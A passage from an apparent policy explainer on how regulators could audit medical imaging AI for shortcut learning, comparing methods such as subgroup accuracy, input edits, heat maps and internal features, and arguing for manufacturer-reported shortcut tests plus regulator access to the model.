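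Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used internal signals to find and reduce shortcuts in four medical datasets. Their software ranks images by how strongly they show a suspected artefact, such as a plaster next to a mole, which saves much of the labelling. But an expert still has to decide which candidates are artefacts, because a skin marking may be irrelevant to the diagnosis while an unusual colour may be part of the disease.

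### What a regulator could use

The methods make different demands on an auditor:

| Method | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing accuracy between hospitals and groups | Outputs | Correct diagnoses, with each patient's hospital, scanner and group |
| Editing a suspected shortcut | Permission to run the model | A specific suspicion and realistic edits |
| Gradient-based heat maps | Weights | Images that contain the shortcut and someone who recognises it |
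| Generated images | Usually the weights | Many images and specialists to describe the changes |
| Internal features | Weights and internal signals | Many cases, names for the features and a test of reliance |

The first obstacle is often getting access to the model. The dermatology audit left out several prominent classifiers because their developers would not share the weights. A regulator, unlike academics, could make access a condition of approval. It could also require details that manufacturers rarely publish, such as which patients already had a chest drain when X-rayed.

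Requiring explanations for a regulator is easier to justify than requiring them at the bedside. A doctor has one heat map and little time to study it, and in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, most of the harm from biased models remained even when heat maps were shown. A regulator can compare thousands of cases, consult specialists and test each suspicion by changing the model's input. A misleading map may also lead a doctor to mistreat a patient, whereas a regulator would lose only some time.

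The evidence does not support requiring only heat maps or SHAP values. Manufacturers would choose the examples, and regulators could learn little from plausible maps about shortcuts that are invisible, spread across the image or absent from the cases shown. A more useful rule would require manufacturers to list the shortcuts they looked for, report what happened when they removed each one, and give results by hospital and patient group. They could use attributions or internal features to decide what to test. The regulator would also need to run the model itself, because the manufacturer may have overlooked an important shortcut.
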